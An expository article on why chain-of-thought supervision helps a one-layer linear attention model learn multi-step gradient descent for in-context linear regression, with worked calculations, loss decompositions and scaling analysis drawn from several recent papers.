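# Chain-of-thought training in a linear model of multi-step reasoning, and why intermediate steps help

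## The two ways of training and the linear regression task

A chain of thought is a sequence of intermediate results that a language model writes out before its final answer. Chain-of-thought training teaches a model these intermediate results together with the answer, and developers widely use it to improve models in mathematics and logical reasoning. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) note in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* that experiments on large models can hardly isolate what the chains contribute, because the other training data and the size of the model also affect performance. To understand why the training works, several groups of theorists have studied a model small enough for exact calculation, a single attention layer that has to recover the weights of a linear equation from examples.

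A model can be trained to add 29 and 57 in two ways. In final-answer training, the model receives the sum as input, and 86 is the only target. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the target. In step supervision, the targets also include the steps of long addition: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carry 0, so the answer is 86. If the model omits the carry and outputs 76, step supervision corrects the error at the carry, while final-answer training only indicates that 76 is wrong.

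The sum comes from *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to write such working into a "scratchpad". The models were trained on sums of up to eight digits, and those without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) obtained similar chains with no training, by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. The name "chain of thought" was first used for prompting and later for training as well.

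### Linear regression inside a prompt

Linear regression is the task of finding the weights of a linear rule from examples of its use. Suppose one receipt shows two apples for a total of 2, and another shows one pear for a total of 2. The quantities on each receipt form an input vector x, and the total is the label y. The prices form the unknown weight vector w∗ = (1, 2). In general there are d weights and n example pairs, and every pair satisfies y = w∗·x.

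Gradient descent finds the weights by repeated correction. It starts from a guess w, usually zero, and measures the squared error of the guess on the examples:

ℓ(w) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (xⱼ·w − yⱼ)²

The gradient of ℓ is the direction in which this error rises fastest. One step moves the guess a short way in the opposite direction, with a step size η:

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − (η/n) Σⱼ xⱼ (xⱼ·wᵢ − yⱼ)

The term in brackets is the current guess's error on label j, and each example moves the guess along that example's input vector in proportion to this error. The sequence w₁, w₂, w₃, … is structured like a chain of thought because each entry is a partial result that follows from the one before.

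The language model receives the regression examples in its prompt. In-context learning is the ability of a model to pick up a task from such examples while its parameters stay fixed. Brown and colleagues (2020) described it in GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations of a task. Training adjusts the network's parameters over many tasks, whereas in-context learning uses the fixed network to estimate the weights of one particular task within a single prompt.

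Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, made linear regression the standard test of in-context learning. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to predict the label of a new input, the query, from a prompt of input-label pairs. Each prompt used its own random 20-dimensional weight vector. Least squares is known to be the best possible method for this task, so they could measure how close the model came to it. With 40 examples in the prompt, the model's normalised squared error was 0.0006. They could also rule out memorisation, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of around 0.2.

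The network was therefore running some procedure on the examples, and researchers then tried to identify it. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2022) studied the question with linear models. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) showed by construction that, with suitable matrices, one pass through one simplified attention layer equals one step of gradient descent. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proved that training such a layer reaches the best parameters. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analysed such a layer in the limit of high dimension.

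In these studies, the model predicted the label of the query. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) instead had the model predict the weight vector itself, a task they named in-context weight prediction. This makes a large difference for a chain of thought, because computing the next gradient step requires all d entries of the current guess. A predicted weight vector contains all of these entries, whereas a predicted label is a single number. The model can therefore write each guess into its context and compute the next step from it, and the steps have the same format as the answer.

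### The layout and the one-step formula

Huang and colleagues draw the entries of every input and of w∗ independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they add no noise to the labels. The inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. The prompt is a matrix whose columns are tokens of 2d + 2 numbers each.

| Rows | Example 1 | … | Example n | Start | After one step |
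|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (d rows) | x₁ | … | xₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Label (1 row) | y₁ | … | yₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate (d rows) | 0 | … | 0 | w₀ = 0 | w₁ |
| Marker (1 row) | 0 | … | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The columns on the right hold the current estimate of the weights, and the marker distinguishes them from the examples. Each reasoning step adds one column.

Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines its tokens. It computes a score between the last column and every column of the prompt, and then forms a sum of the columns weighted by their scores. Standard attention first passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores, so its output is a polynomial in its input. A residual connection adds the result to the old last column. With Z for the prompt, z for its last column,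 and P and Q for the two matrices that training adjusts, the output is

z + (1/n) P Z Zᵀ Q z

The computation uses only a d×d block W in Q, a d×d block V in P, and one other entry of Q, which Huang and colleagues fix at −1.

1. The last column is (0, 0, wᵢ, 1). Multiplication by Q gives (W wᵢ, −1, 0, 0). The estimate now stands in the rows where the examples have their inputs, and the marker has become a −1 in the label row.
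2. The score of example j is the product of this vector with (xⱼ, yⱼ, 0, 0), which is xⱼ·W wᵢ − yⱼ. For W = I this is exactly the miss on label j. Earlier estimates have zeros in the upper rows, so their scores are zero and they have no influence on the next step.
3. The layer adds up the example columns, each multiplied by its score. P takes the input part of that sum, multiplies it by V and places it in the estimate rows, where the residual connection adds wᵢ.

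The result is wᵢ + (1/n) V Σⱼ xⱼ (xⱼ·W wᵢ − yⱼ). Since yⱼ = xⱼ·w∗, the examples enter only through the matrix S = XXᵀ/n, where X has the inputs as its columns. S is the sample covariance of the examples, and with it the formula becomes short:

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ + V S (W wᵢ − w∗)

For V = −ηI and W = I, this becomes wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − η S (wᵢ − w∗). The product S (wᵢ − w∗) is the gradient of ℓ at wᵢ, so the layer performs exactly one gradient step. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) gives the same expression for the gradient. The layer's output column has the form (0, 0, wᵢ₊₁, 1), so it can be used as input to the next pass.

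V sets the size and direction of the update, and W sets how the layer uses its current estimate. W also determines whether an estimate that has reached w∗ stays there. With W = I it does, whatever V is, but with a different W it generally drifts away. W has no effect on the first step because the initial estimate is zero, so the first output is −V S w∗ for every W.

That fact explains why the papers train different matrices. Huang and colleagues train V and W together. Javanmard and colleagues train on final answers from an empty slot, so W stays at its starting value, in effect the identity, and only V changes. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, also train on final answers and fix W = I. In their later paper on chain supervision, they hold V at −ηI and train W.

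### Training and testing in this task

Step supervision uses a chain of k gradient steps as its teacher. At each position, the prompt contains the correct steps so far, and the target is the next step. This is teacher forcing, so the model never trains on its own previous steps. Huang and colleagues add the true weights w∗ as a last target after the k steps. Takanami and Pehlevan do not, so the true weights are never a target in their chain training.

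In final-answer training, the prompt ends with the empty slot and w∗ is the only target. The model must estimate w∗ in one pass through this layer, and Huang and colleagues proved that one pass can do no better than a single gradient step.

At test time, the model runs without a teacher for t steps on its own outputs, and t may be larger than k. The evaluation loss is half the expected squared distance between w∗ and the final estimate after these t steps. A low training loss does not guarantee a low evaluation loss. Training measures each step after correct previous steps, but in use an early error becomes part of the input to all later steps, as Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain for multi-step models in general in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*. When taking more reasoning steps increases the error, the literature calls it overthinking.

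### Two steps by hand

We can do the full calculation with just the two receipts, where n = d = 2, x₁ = (2, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and both labels equal 2. The step size is η = 0.4, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so η/n = 0.2.

At w₀ = (0, 0), both misses are −2. The sum of the inputs, each weighted by its miss, is (2, 0)·(−2) + (0, 1)·(−2) = (−4, −2). The step subtracts 0.2 times this sum, which gives w₁ = (0.8, 0.4).

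With w₁, the predicted totals are 1.6 and 0.4, so the misses are −0.4 and −1.6. The weighted sum is (−0.8, −1.6), which gives w₂ = (0.8, 0.4) + (0.16, 0.32) = (0.96, 0.72).

For step supervision the vectors (0.8, 0.4) and (0.96, 0.72) are the intermediate targets. For final-answer training the one target is (1, 2).

After two steps the apple price is almost right, but the pear price is still far off. This is because S, for these receipts, is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and ½. Each step multiplies the error in the apple price by 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and the error in the pear price by 1 − 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. Reducing the error to below one per cent of its starting value therefore takes 3 steps for apples and 21 for pears.

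S is rarely diagonal, but it always has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it merely stretches a vector by some factor λ, the eigenvalue. Along each of them gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ per step. In matrix form, after k steps from zero,

w∗ − wₖ = (I − ηS)ᵏ w∗

A small eigenvalue means slow progress. An eigenvalue of zero means none, and above 2/η the error grows with every step.

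### How widely the eigenvalues spread

For isotropic data, the average of S is the identity. With unlimited examples, S equals the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and every error shrinks by the same factor, 1 − η. With fewer examples, some directions are covered better than others by chance. How uneven the coverage is depends on the number of examples per dimension, α = n/d.

When n and d both grow and α stays fixed, the distribution of the eigenvalues approaches a fixed curve, given by the Marchenko–Pastur law, between (1 − 1/√α)² and (1 + 1/√α)². The eigenvalues have mean 1 and variance 1/α. If α is below 1, there are fewer examples than unknowns, and a share 1 − α of the eigenvalues is also exactly zero. The prompt contains no information about w∗ along the corresponding eigenvectors, and further steps cannot supply it.

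The formula for the edges gives the following values. The last column is the number of gradient steps needed, at η = 0.4, to reduce the slowest-decaying error a hundredfold.

| Examples per dimension, α | Lower edge | Upper edge | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | no finite number |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 132 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 12 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1 | 10 |

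The published results correspond to different rows of this table. Huang and colleagues let n grow faster than d, by a power of the logarithm of d, so that S comes close to the identity and the directions hardly interact. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, keep n proportional to d, with at least ten examples per dimension. They need S to stay away from the identity because they study the Heavy-Ball method, a variant of gradient descent that adds part of the previous movement to each step. Near S = I, this method converges no faster than plain gradient descent.

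Takanami and Pehlevan also fix α, and they fix the number of training tasks per dimension, τ = M/d, where M is the number of training tasks. Huang and colleagues instead average the loss over the whole distribution of tasks, as if M were infinite. For chains of k steps, the amount of step-by-step training data is φ = τ(k − 1). The first step of each chain isn't counted because it starts from the empty slot and carries no information about W.

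### What the model idealises

The single layer is probably the strongest simplification. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues solved 20-dimensional regression almost perfectly in one pass, without a chain of thought. A deep network can carry out several steps of a computation internally, so the limit of one gradient step per pass is specific to the one-layer model.

The missing softmax matters less for linear regression than for other tasks. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* that when the labels depend on a nonlinear function of w·x, linear attention extracts only the linear part of that function and the rest acts as noise. For quadratic functions, Li and colleagues needed three attention heads with nonlinear activations to reproduce a gradient step. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic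 Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends weight prediction to classification, using softmax attention.

Real inputs are not isotropic. Javanmard and colleagues allow any input covariance, and in that setting plain gradient descent converges slowly along some directions no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

Finally, every chain in the training data comes from a known algorithm, gradient descent with one fixed step size. The chains contain no mistakes or detours, and every step applies the same rule. Long addition also uses the same rule for every column, but a word problem may need a multiplication and then a subtraction. Huang and colleagues say that their analysis covers only the simplest iterative tasks. Gradient descent is not necessarily the best algorithm for the task. When Cai and Cao continued the training with w∗ as the target of every step, the model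 moved from gradient descent to a close approximation of the faster Heavy-Ball method, which had appeared nowhere in its training data.

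## How the training loss splits into steps

Huang and colleagues train the layer with a loss that has one term for each pass. The teacher's chain is w₀ = 0, w₁, …, wₖ. The layer has to output wᵢ₊₁ when given wᵢ for i < k, and the true weights w∗ when given wₖ. A chain with k = 2 therefore contributes three terms, with the targets w₁, w₂ and w∗.

Write f(w) = w + V S (W w − w∗) for the output of one pass that starts from the estimate w. The loss is then

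L = ½ E [ Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ ‖f(wᵢ) − wᵢ₊₁‖² + ‖f(wₖ) − w∗‖² ]

Here E is the average over prompts and true weights, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The sum contains k step terms, and the final term compares the output with the answer. Li and colleagues use the same loss. Takanami and Pehlevan keep only the step terms and average them, as do Cai and Cao in their first stage of training.

### Why every pass starts from a correct estimate

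Teacher forcing makes the loss calculable because the input of every pass is the teacher's estimate wᵢ = (I − (I − ηS)ⁱ) w∗, which doesn't contain the trained matrices V and W. These matrices therefore enter each term of the loss through a single pass, and the most complicated part of that pass's error is the product of V, S and W.

Without teacher forcing, the expressions grow with every step. The model's first output would be −VSw∗ and its second −(2VS + VSWVS)w∗. Each further pass would add one more factor of V and one more of W. Cai and Cao drop teacher forcing in their second training stage and note that the loss then has no clean analytic form.

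Teacher forcing also keeps the terms of the loss separate. Huang and colleagues point out that the gradient of the whole loss is the sum of the gradients of its terms, so we can examine each step on its own. They compare the procedure to pretraining, in which a language model predicts the next token of a given text. The comparison is loose, but a language model in pretraining also continues a correct text rather than its own output.

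### The error of one step

Let rᵢ = w∗ − wᵢ be the part of the true weights that the teacher's estimate still lacks after i steps. From the formula for gradient descent, rᵢ = (I − ηS)ⁱ w∗. The layer and the teacher both start from wᵢ, so the error of the step is the difference between their two updates:

1. The layer's update is VS(Wwᵢ − w∗).
2. The teacher's update is −ηS(wᵢ − w∗), which equals ηSrᵢ.
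3. Subtracting and replacing wᵢ by w∗ − rᵢ gives the error of step i: VS(W − I)w∗ − (VSW + ηS)rᵢ.

The final term has w∗ as its target in place of wₖ₊₁. The same substitution gives its error as

VS(W − I)w∗ − (I + VSW)rₖ

It helps to sort the step error by its causes. Since w∗ = wᵢ + rᵢ, we can also write it as

VS(W − I)wᵢ − (V + ηI)Srᵢ

The first part is zero if W = I, and otherwise its size depends on wᵢ, the part of the answer already in the estimate. The second part is zero if V = −ηI, and otherwise its size depends on rᵢ, the part still missing. Mistakes in W therefore matter mainly near the end of a chain, and mistakes in V matter mainly at the start.

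### What exact gradient descent leaves over

With V = −ηI and W = I, both parts of the step error vanish, for every prompt and every i. The final term doesn't vanish. Its error becomes −(I − ηS)rₖ, which is −rₖ₊₁, so the whole loss reduces to

½ E ‖(I − ηS)ᵏ⁺¹ w∗‖²

This remainder is how far gradient descent itself is from the final target after k + 1 steps. With the two receipts and k = 2, the target is (1, 2), but a perfect gradient step from w₂ = (0.96, 0.72) only reaches (0.992, 0.976). The pear price is still off by more than 1, even though the model has copied gradient descent without error.

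At this setting the model makes no step errors, so its own outputs match the teacher's chain and the evaluation loss after k + 1 passes equals the training loss. Huang and colleagues obtain the same expression. A longer chain reduces the remainder. When S = I and η = 0.4, the remainder is about 0.0000066 per direction for k = 10. The total over all d directions grows with d, so k has to grow to keep it small, but only in proportion to log d.

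Takanami and Pehlevan's setting has no final term and therefore no remainder. Exact gradient descent there gives a loss of exactly zero for chains of any length.

### Two numbers for each direction

The powers of S in rᵢ make the averages hard to calculate. They are simple when the prompt contains infinitely many examples, because S is then the identity. Huang and colleagues start their proof from this case and treat the effect of a finite n as a small perturbation.

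With S = I the directions don't interact. If V and W share their eigenvectors, as they do in Huang and colleagues' analysis, each direction has just two numbers, the eigenvalue v of V and the eigenvalue ω of W. Gradient descent corresponds to v = −η and ω = 1. The missing part after i steps is (1 − η)ⁱ times the true weight, so the error of step i, measured in units of that weight, is

−(v + η)(1 − η)ⁱ − v(1 − ω)(1 − (1 − η)ⁱ)

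At i = 0 this is −(v + η), and ω doesn't appear, so the first step determines only the step size. v also has its greatest influence at this step, because the factor (1 − η)ⁱ shrinks afterward. Takanami and Pehlevan use the first step to justify simplifying the model by fixing the coefficient with which the layer adds the labels to its estimate. They show that training would set this coefficient to η anyway, because the first step starts from zero and a model with any other coefficient would get that step wrong.

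Late in the chain, (1 − η)ⁱ is close to zero and the error approaches −v(1 − ω). The estimate is now nearly right, so the correct next step is to leave it almost unchanged, which the layer does only if ω = 1. The late steps determine ω because each one adds to the loss when ω differs from 1.

Suppose η = 0.4 and compare two imperfect models. The short-step model has v = −0.3 and ω = 1, so it moves in the right direction but not far enough. The drifting model has the correct v = −0.4 but ω = 0.9. The numbers below are calculated from the formula using these values, not taken from a published experiment.

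| Pass starting from | Error of short-step model | Error of drifting model |
|---|---|---|
| w₀ | −0.100 | 0 |
| w₁ | −0.060 | 0.016 |
| w₂ | −0.036 | 0.026 |
| w₅ | −0.008 | 0.037 |
| w₉ | −0.001 | 0.040 |
| **Loss per direction** | | |
| k = 10 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| k = 40 | 0.008 | 0.030 |

The short-step model's loss hardly changes when the chain is four times as long. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first few steps, and it approaches (v + η)²/(2η(2 − η)), or 0.0078, as the chain grows. The drifting model predicts the first step exactly, but each late step adds about 0.0008 to its loss. Its loss is lower than the short-step model's up to k = 12 and higher from k = 13 on.

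The same imbalance appears in Huang and colleagues' equations for how v and ω change during training. The term with (1 − ω)² has a factor of k + 1, while the term that remains at ω = 1 has a factor that doesn't depend on k.

Dividing the loss by the number of terms changes how it varies with k, but not how the two models compare at a given k. The short-step model's average loss per term falls from 0.0007 at k = 10 to 0.0002 at k = 40, while the drifting model's rises from 0.0005 to 0.0007. Under an averaged loss, longer chains weaken the evidence about the step size because the informative early steps make up a smaller share of the terms.

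### From step errors to the final error

The two models also show that a lower training loss can come with a much higher evaluation loss. For k = 10, the drifting model has the lower training loss, but after 11 passes on its own outputs its estimate is 10 per cent too large and its evaluation loss per direction is 0.0053. The short-step model's estimate is 2 per cent too small, and its evaluation loss is 0.0002, about 27 times smaller.

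Li and colleagues derive the relation that explains this. Let eᵢ be the error of the pass from the correct wᵢ, measured against the next gradient step, and let J = I + VSW. When the model runs on its own outputs, the difference between its estimate and w∗ after k + 1 passes is

−rₖ₊₁ + Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ Jᵏ⁻ⁱ eᵢ

The first part is again the distance that gradient descent leaves. In the sum, each step error is multiplied by J once for every later step. For the short-step model J is 0.7, so its large early errors have shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For the drifting model J is 0.64, which shrinks old errors even faster, but each late step adds a new error of 0.04. These errors add up to 0.04/(1 − 0.64), or 0.11, so the estimate settles 11 per cent above the true weight. If J had an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, old errors would grow.

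### How the final target distorts short chains

Exact gradient descent doesn't quite minimise the loss, because the final target lies beyond the next gradient step. When S = I, the output of a pass is a straight-line function of the current estimate, with intercept −v and slope 1 + vω. In units of the true weight, the step terms give points on the line 0.4 + 0.6w, which is gradient descent with η = 0.4. The final term adds a point at height 1, which is 0.6ᵏ⁺¹ above that line. Minimising the loss means fitting a line to all k + 1 points by least squares.

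The table shows the results of this fit for several chain lengths. The last column is the value the estimate approaches if the fitted model keeps running. The correct value is 1. These numbers also come from arithmetic, not from published results.

| k | Best v | Best ω | Estimate after many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.400 | −1.25 | grows without limit |
| 2 | −0.367 | 0.26 | 3.79 |
| 5 | −0.393 | 0.956 | 1.05 |
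| 10 | −0.3997 | 0.9987 | 1.001 |

For k = 1 there are only two points, so a line can pass through both. The model's first output is 0.4 and its second is exactly 1, so its training loss and its evaluation loss after two passes are both zero. A third pass gives 1.9, so the model reaches w∗ in two steps but does not stay there. By k = 10 the extra point is so close to the line that the fit is practically gradient descent.

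Only the final term causes the distortion. Without it, as in the loss of Takanami and Pehlevan, all points lie on the gradient-descent line, and any two different points determine that line. A chain with k = 1 would then give only one point, at an estimate of zero, which does not determine the slope.

### When the directions differ

With a finite number of examples, the same step can be late for one direction and early for another. After two steps with the receipts, the estimate contains 96 per cent of the apple price but only 36 per cent of the pear price. The next step is therefore mainly a check that W leaves a correct value alone for apples, while for pears it is still mainly a check on the step size.

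These differences between directions also make a chain more informative. If S = I, every estimate in a chain is a multiple of w∗, so the whole chain tests W along a single direction, and a longer chain only repeats the test. If the eigenvalues of S differ, the proportions between an estimate's entries change from step to step. In the receipts example, the estimates are (0.8, 0.4) and then (0.96, 0.72), which point in different directions. With V = −ηI, the step error is −ηS(W − I)wᵢ, so these two estimates test W along two directions.

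Takanami and Pehlevan prove this for random inputs when there are more examples than dimensions. The k − 1 estimates between the zero start and the end of a chain are then linearly independent, up to the limit set by d. They conclude that a chain's value comes from the diversity of its intermediate states rather than the number of steps. This question doesn't arise for Huang and colleagues because they average over unlimited tasks, and the vectors w∗ cover all directions on their own.

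### Training on the final answer alone

Setting k = 0 removes all the step terms and leaves only the final one, which now starts from w₀ = 0. The missing part r₀ is the whole of w∗, and the error becomes

VS(W − I)w∗ − (I + VSW)w∗ = −(I + VS)w∗

The loss is ½ E ‖(I + VS)w∗‖², which does not depend on W. The gradient confirms this. For a pass that starts from wᵢ, the gradient with respect to W is an outer product with wᵢ as one factor, so it is zero whenever wᵢ is zero. This holds for each prompt, not just on average, so more training data cannot help.

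This is why W keeps its starting value when Javanmard and colleagues train on final answers. For isotropic inputs, Huang and colleagues find that the best V corresponds to a single gradient step of size n/(n + d + 1). In their experiments, n = 20 and d = 10, so the step size is about 0.65. This is larger than the teacher's 0.4 because the model has to get as close as possible to w∗ in one pass.

Final-answer training thus provides no information about how to use an intermediate result. If S = I and v = −1, the first pass gives w∗ exactly. With W = I, the second pass leaves this estimate unchanged. With W = 0, the layer does not use its estimate and adds the same vector again, which gives 2w∗, then 3w∗. Both models have zero training loss. If a model trained on final answers improves when it iterates, the improvement comes from the initial W that the researchers chose.

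This result depends on the zero start, however, and not only on the missing intermediate targets. Suppose that training still uses w∗ as its one target but begins from a random estimate w₀, independent of w∗, with mean zero and no preferred direction. The error of the pass is then

(I + VSW)w₀ − (I + VS)w∗

Because w₀ and w∗ are independent, the mixed terms average to zero and the loss splits into one part for each vector. For V = vI and W = ωI, the part with w∗ is smallest at v = −n/(n + d + 1). The part with w₀ has the same form with vω in place of v, so it is smallest at vω = −n/(n + d + 1). Both conditions hold only if ω = 1. According to this calculation, training on final answers from random estimates would recover the correct W without any intermediate targets. This is again arithmetic on the formula, not a published result.

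In this model, training W requires inputs that contain a nonzero estimate. A teacher's chain supplies them because each intermediate result is the target of one pass and the input to the next.

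## When the error stays small as the dimension grows

Without a chain, the layer must estimate w∗ from the examples in a single pass. Starting from zero, it outputs −VSw∗, where V is fixed and the layer computes Sw∗ from the examples as (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ. Recovering w∗ from Sw∗ requires the inverse of S, which is different for every prompt, so no fixed V can supply it.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, made essentially this argument about a layer that predicts a query's label. The best predictor in their setting is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It needs a matrix inverse, but a layer of linear attention can only compute a linear or quadratic function of the inputs. They proved that the best such layer takes one step of gradient descent from zero. This also holds when the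 labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, which suggests that the limit comes from the layer rather than the task.

### The best single pass

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues extends the result to weight prediction and gives the best step size for final-answer training, η∗ = n/(n + d + 1). The proof shows that replacing the target w∗ with the one-step estimate η∗Sw∗ changes the loss only by a constant. The error in the one-step estimate is therefore uncorrelated with any adjustment the layer could make to its output, and the loss is smallest exactly when the output equals that estimate. Mahankali and colleagues express their step size as a ratio of two averages, which equals n/(n + d + 1 + σ²) for labels with noise of variance σ². The two formulas are the same when the noise is zero.

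We can check the step size and find the loss with two facts about Gaussian inputs. The average of S is I, and the average of S² is I times (n + d + 1)/n. For a step of size a, the loss is

½ E‖(I − aS)w∗‖² = (d/2) · (1 − 2a + a²(n + d + 1)/n)

This is a parabola in a with its minimum at a = η∗, where the loss equals

½ d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1)

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, d = 10 and n = 20, so the best single pass has a loss of 110/62, or about 1.77, compared with 5 for an estimate of zero. The best step is shorter than 1 because S varies from prompt to prompt, and a longer step would amplify that variation.

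Corollary 3.1 gives a lower bound of order d²/n on the loss. When n exceeds d only by a factor that is a power of log d, this bound grows without limit as d grows. The corollary puts no condition on n, but the exact formula shows that the order d²/n is correct only when n is at least comparable to d. For much smaller n, d²/n would exceed d/2, the loss from guessing zero.

### Total error and relative error

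A loss that grows without limit sounds like complete failure, but part of the growth comes from the units. Every entry of w∗ has variance 1, so the squared length of w∗ is d on average and the loss of guessing zero is d/2. Dividing the one-pass loss by d/2 gives the relative error,

(d + 1)/(n + d + 1)

This is the share of the squared length of w∗ that the best single pass does not recover. If n grows faster than d, this share goes to zero, even while the loss diverges.

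In the formal version of Huang and colleagues' theorem on chains, n is proportional to d·log⁵ d. The following values come from the exact formula with n = d·ln⁵ d.

| Dimension d | Examples n | One-pass loss | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 207,000 | 0.024 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 million | 0.032 | 0.00006 |
| 1 million | 503 billion | 0.99 | 0.000002 |
| 1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 131 | 0.0000003 |

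With this many examples, a single pass estimates w∗ very accurately at any realistic dimension. Its loss doesn't reach 1 until about a million dimensions, where the squared error is two millionths of the squared length of w∗. The divergence in Corollary 3.1 is correct, but it is a poor measure of the estimate's accuracy.

Takanami and Pehlevan avoid the issue by dividing the error by d. In their later paper on chain supervision, they instead draw w∗ with an expected squared length of 1. With either convention, the reported error is already relative.

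### What a chain achieves

Theorem 3.2 uses the same layer with V = −ηI and W = I, and lets it run for k + 1 passes. After t passes the estimate is q(S)·Sw∗, where

q(λ) = η Σⱼ₌₀ᵗ⁻¹ (1 − ηλ)ʲ

This is the start of a geometric series that sums to 1/λ. So a chain builds up the missing inverse of S one power at a time, and each prompt gets its own inverse because S comes from that prompt's examples.

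The theorem proves that such matrices exist, but not that training finds them. It requires that n exceed d by a factor of log⁵ d, that k be at least C log d for a constant C, and that η lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The loss then falls to 1/poly(d), meaning at most one over some power of d. In relative terms, Huang and colleagues prove that the error is 1/polylog(d) for one pass, where polylog(d) is a power of log d, and 1/poly(d) for the chain.

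The length of the chain follows from the loss that gradient descent leaves over after k + 1 passes. For S close to I, this is about

½ d (1 − η)^(2(k+1))

For this to be at most ε, we need

k + 1 ≥ ln(d/2ε) / (2 ln(1/(1 − η)))

With d = 1000, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the numerator is ln(500,000) = 13.1 and the denominator is 1.39. Their ratio is 9.5, so ten passes are enough. The loss is 0.0019 after nine passes and 0.0005 after ten.

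With k = C ln d, the loss is of order d to the power 1 − 2C ln(1/(1 − η)), which shrinks as d grows only if C is greater than 1/(2 ln(1/(1 − η))). This minimum is 0.72 for η = 0.5 and 4.7 for η = 0.1. The bound in the formal theorem is d to the power −C ln(1/(1 − η)). The last line of its proof drops a factor of d, so the bound requires a C roughly twice the minimum, but the conclusion that the loss falls like a power of d still holds.

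### Too few examples

To justify replacing S by I in the calculation above, Huang and colleagues write S as I plus a random deviation and expand the powers of I − ηS. The deviation averages to zero, so its first-order effect vanishes. The second-order effect changes the loss by a relative amount of order k²d/n. For k of order log d, this is small only if n is much larger than d·log² d. Choosing n = d·log⁵ d makes the relative change of order 1/log³ d.

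With fewer examples the eigenvalues of S spread out, and the small ones set the pace. Takanami and Pehlevan give the error for this case in the limit of large d. When the labels have no noise, the relative error after t gradient steps is the average of

(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ

over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of the eigenvalues λ. Multiplying by d/2 gives an estimate of the loss.

Huang and colleagues' experiment has two examples per dimension, so the eigenvalues range from 0.086 to 2.91. At η = 0.4, each pass leaves 60 per cent of the error in a direction with eigenvalue 1, and almost none remains after 11 passes. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.086, each pass leaves 97 per cent of the error, and 68 per cent remains after 11 passes. These figures are large-d estimates calculated from the formula, not measurements.

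| | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Best single pass (exact) | 1.77 |
| k = 10 | 0.19 |
| k = 20 | 0.048 |
| k = 40 | 0.0055 |

With S = I, the loss at k = 10 would be 0.00007, nearly three thousand times smaller, so the spread of the eigenvalues accounts for almost all the remaining error. Huang and colleagues report that the loss of their trained models is near zero at k = 10 and keeps falling up to k = 40, which fits the estimates. Their theorem assumes far more than twenty examples for ten dimensions, so the experiment shows an advantage for chains in a range that the proof does not cover.

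Examples and steps can substitute for each other. If d = 1000 again and the loss has to be at most 0.001, a single pass needs about 500 million examples, because its loss falls only in proportion to 1/n. The next table shows how many passes a chain needs for each number of examples, both with a step size of 0.5 and with the best fixed step size for that number. All rows except the first are again large-d estimates from the formula.

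| Examples in the prompt | Passes at η = 0.5 | Passes at the best fixed η |
|---|---|---|
| 501 million | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 9 |
| 2,000 | about 90 | about 67 |

Cutting the number of examples from 501 million to 100,000 takes one extra pass at η = 0.5. The factor log⁵ d, which would mean almost 16 million examples here, is needed more for the proof than for the method. The number of passes rises steeply only when n comes close to d.

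At n = d the examples in the prompt still determine w∗, since S almost surely has an inverse. But the lower edge of the eigenvalues is then zero, and the relative error falls only like 1/√(2πηt). At η = 0.4, gradient descent would need about 400,000 steps to reduce the error to 0.001.

### Too few steps, and too many

If k stays fixed while d grows, the loss grows in proportion to d. Six passes at η = 0.5 leave a loss of d/8192 even with unlimited examples, which is 0.12 for a thousand dimensions and 122 for a million. Each further pass divides the loss by four, which offsets a fourfold increase in d, so k needs to grow only logarithmically with d to keep the loss from growing.

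The logarithm also depends on how the error is normalised. The same six passes leave a relative error of (1 − η)¹² = 0.0002 in any dimension, so the number of steps needed to reach a given precision in each weight does not grow with d. The chain has to lengthen with log d only if the total error across all d weights must stay below a fixed amount. Takanami and Pehlevan can therefore hold the number of steps constant while they let d go to infinity.

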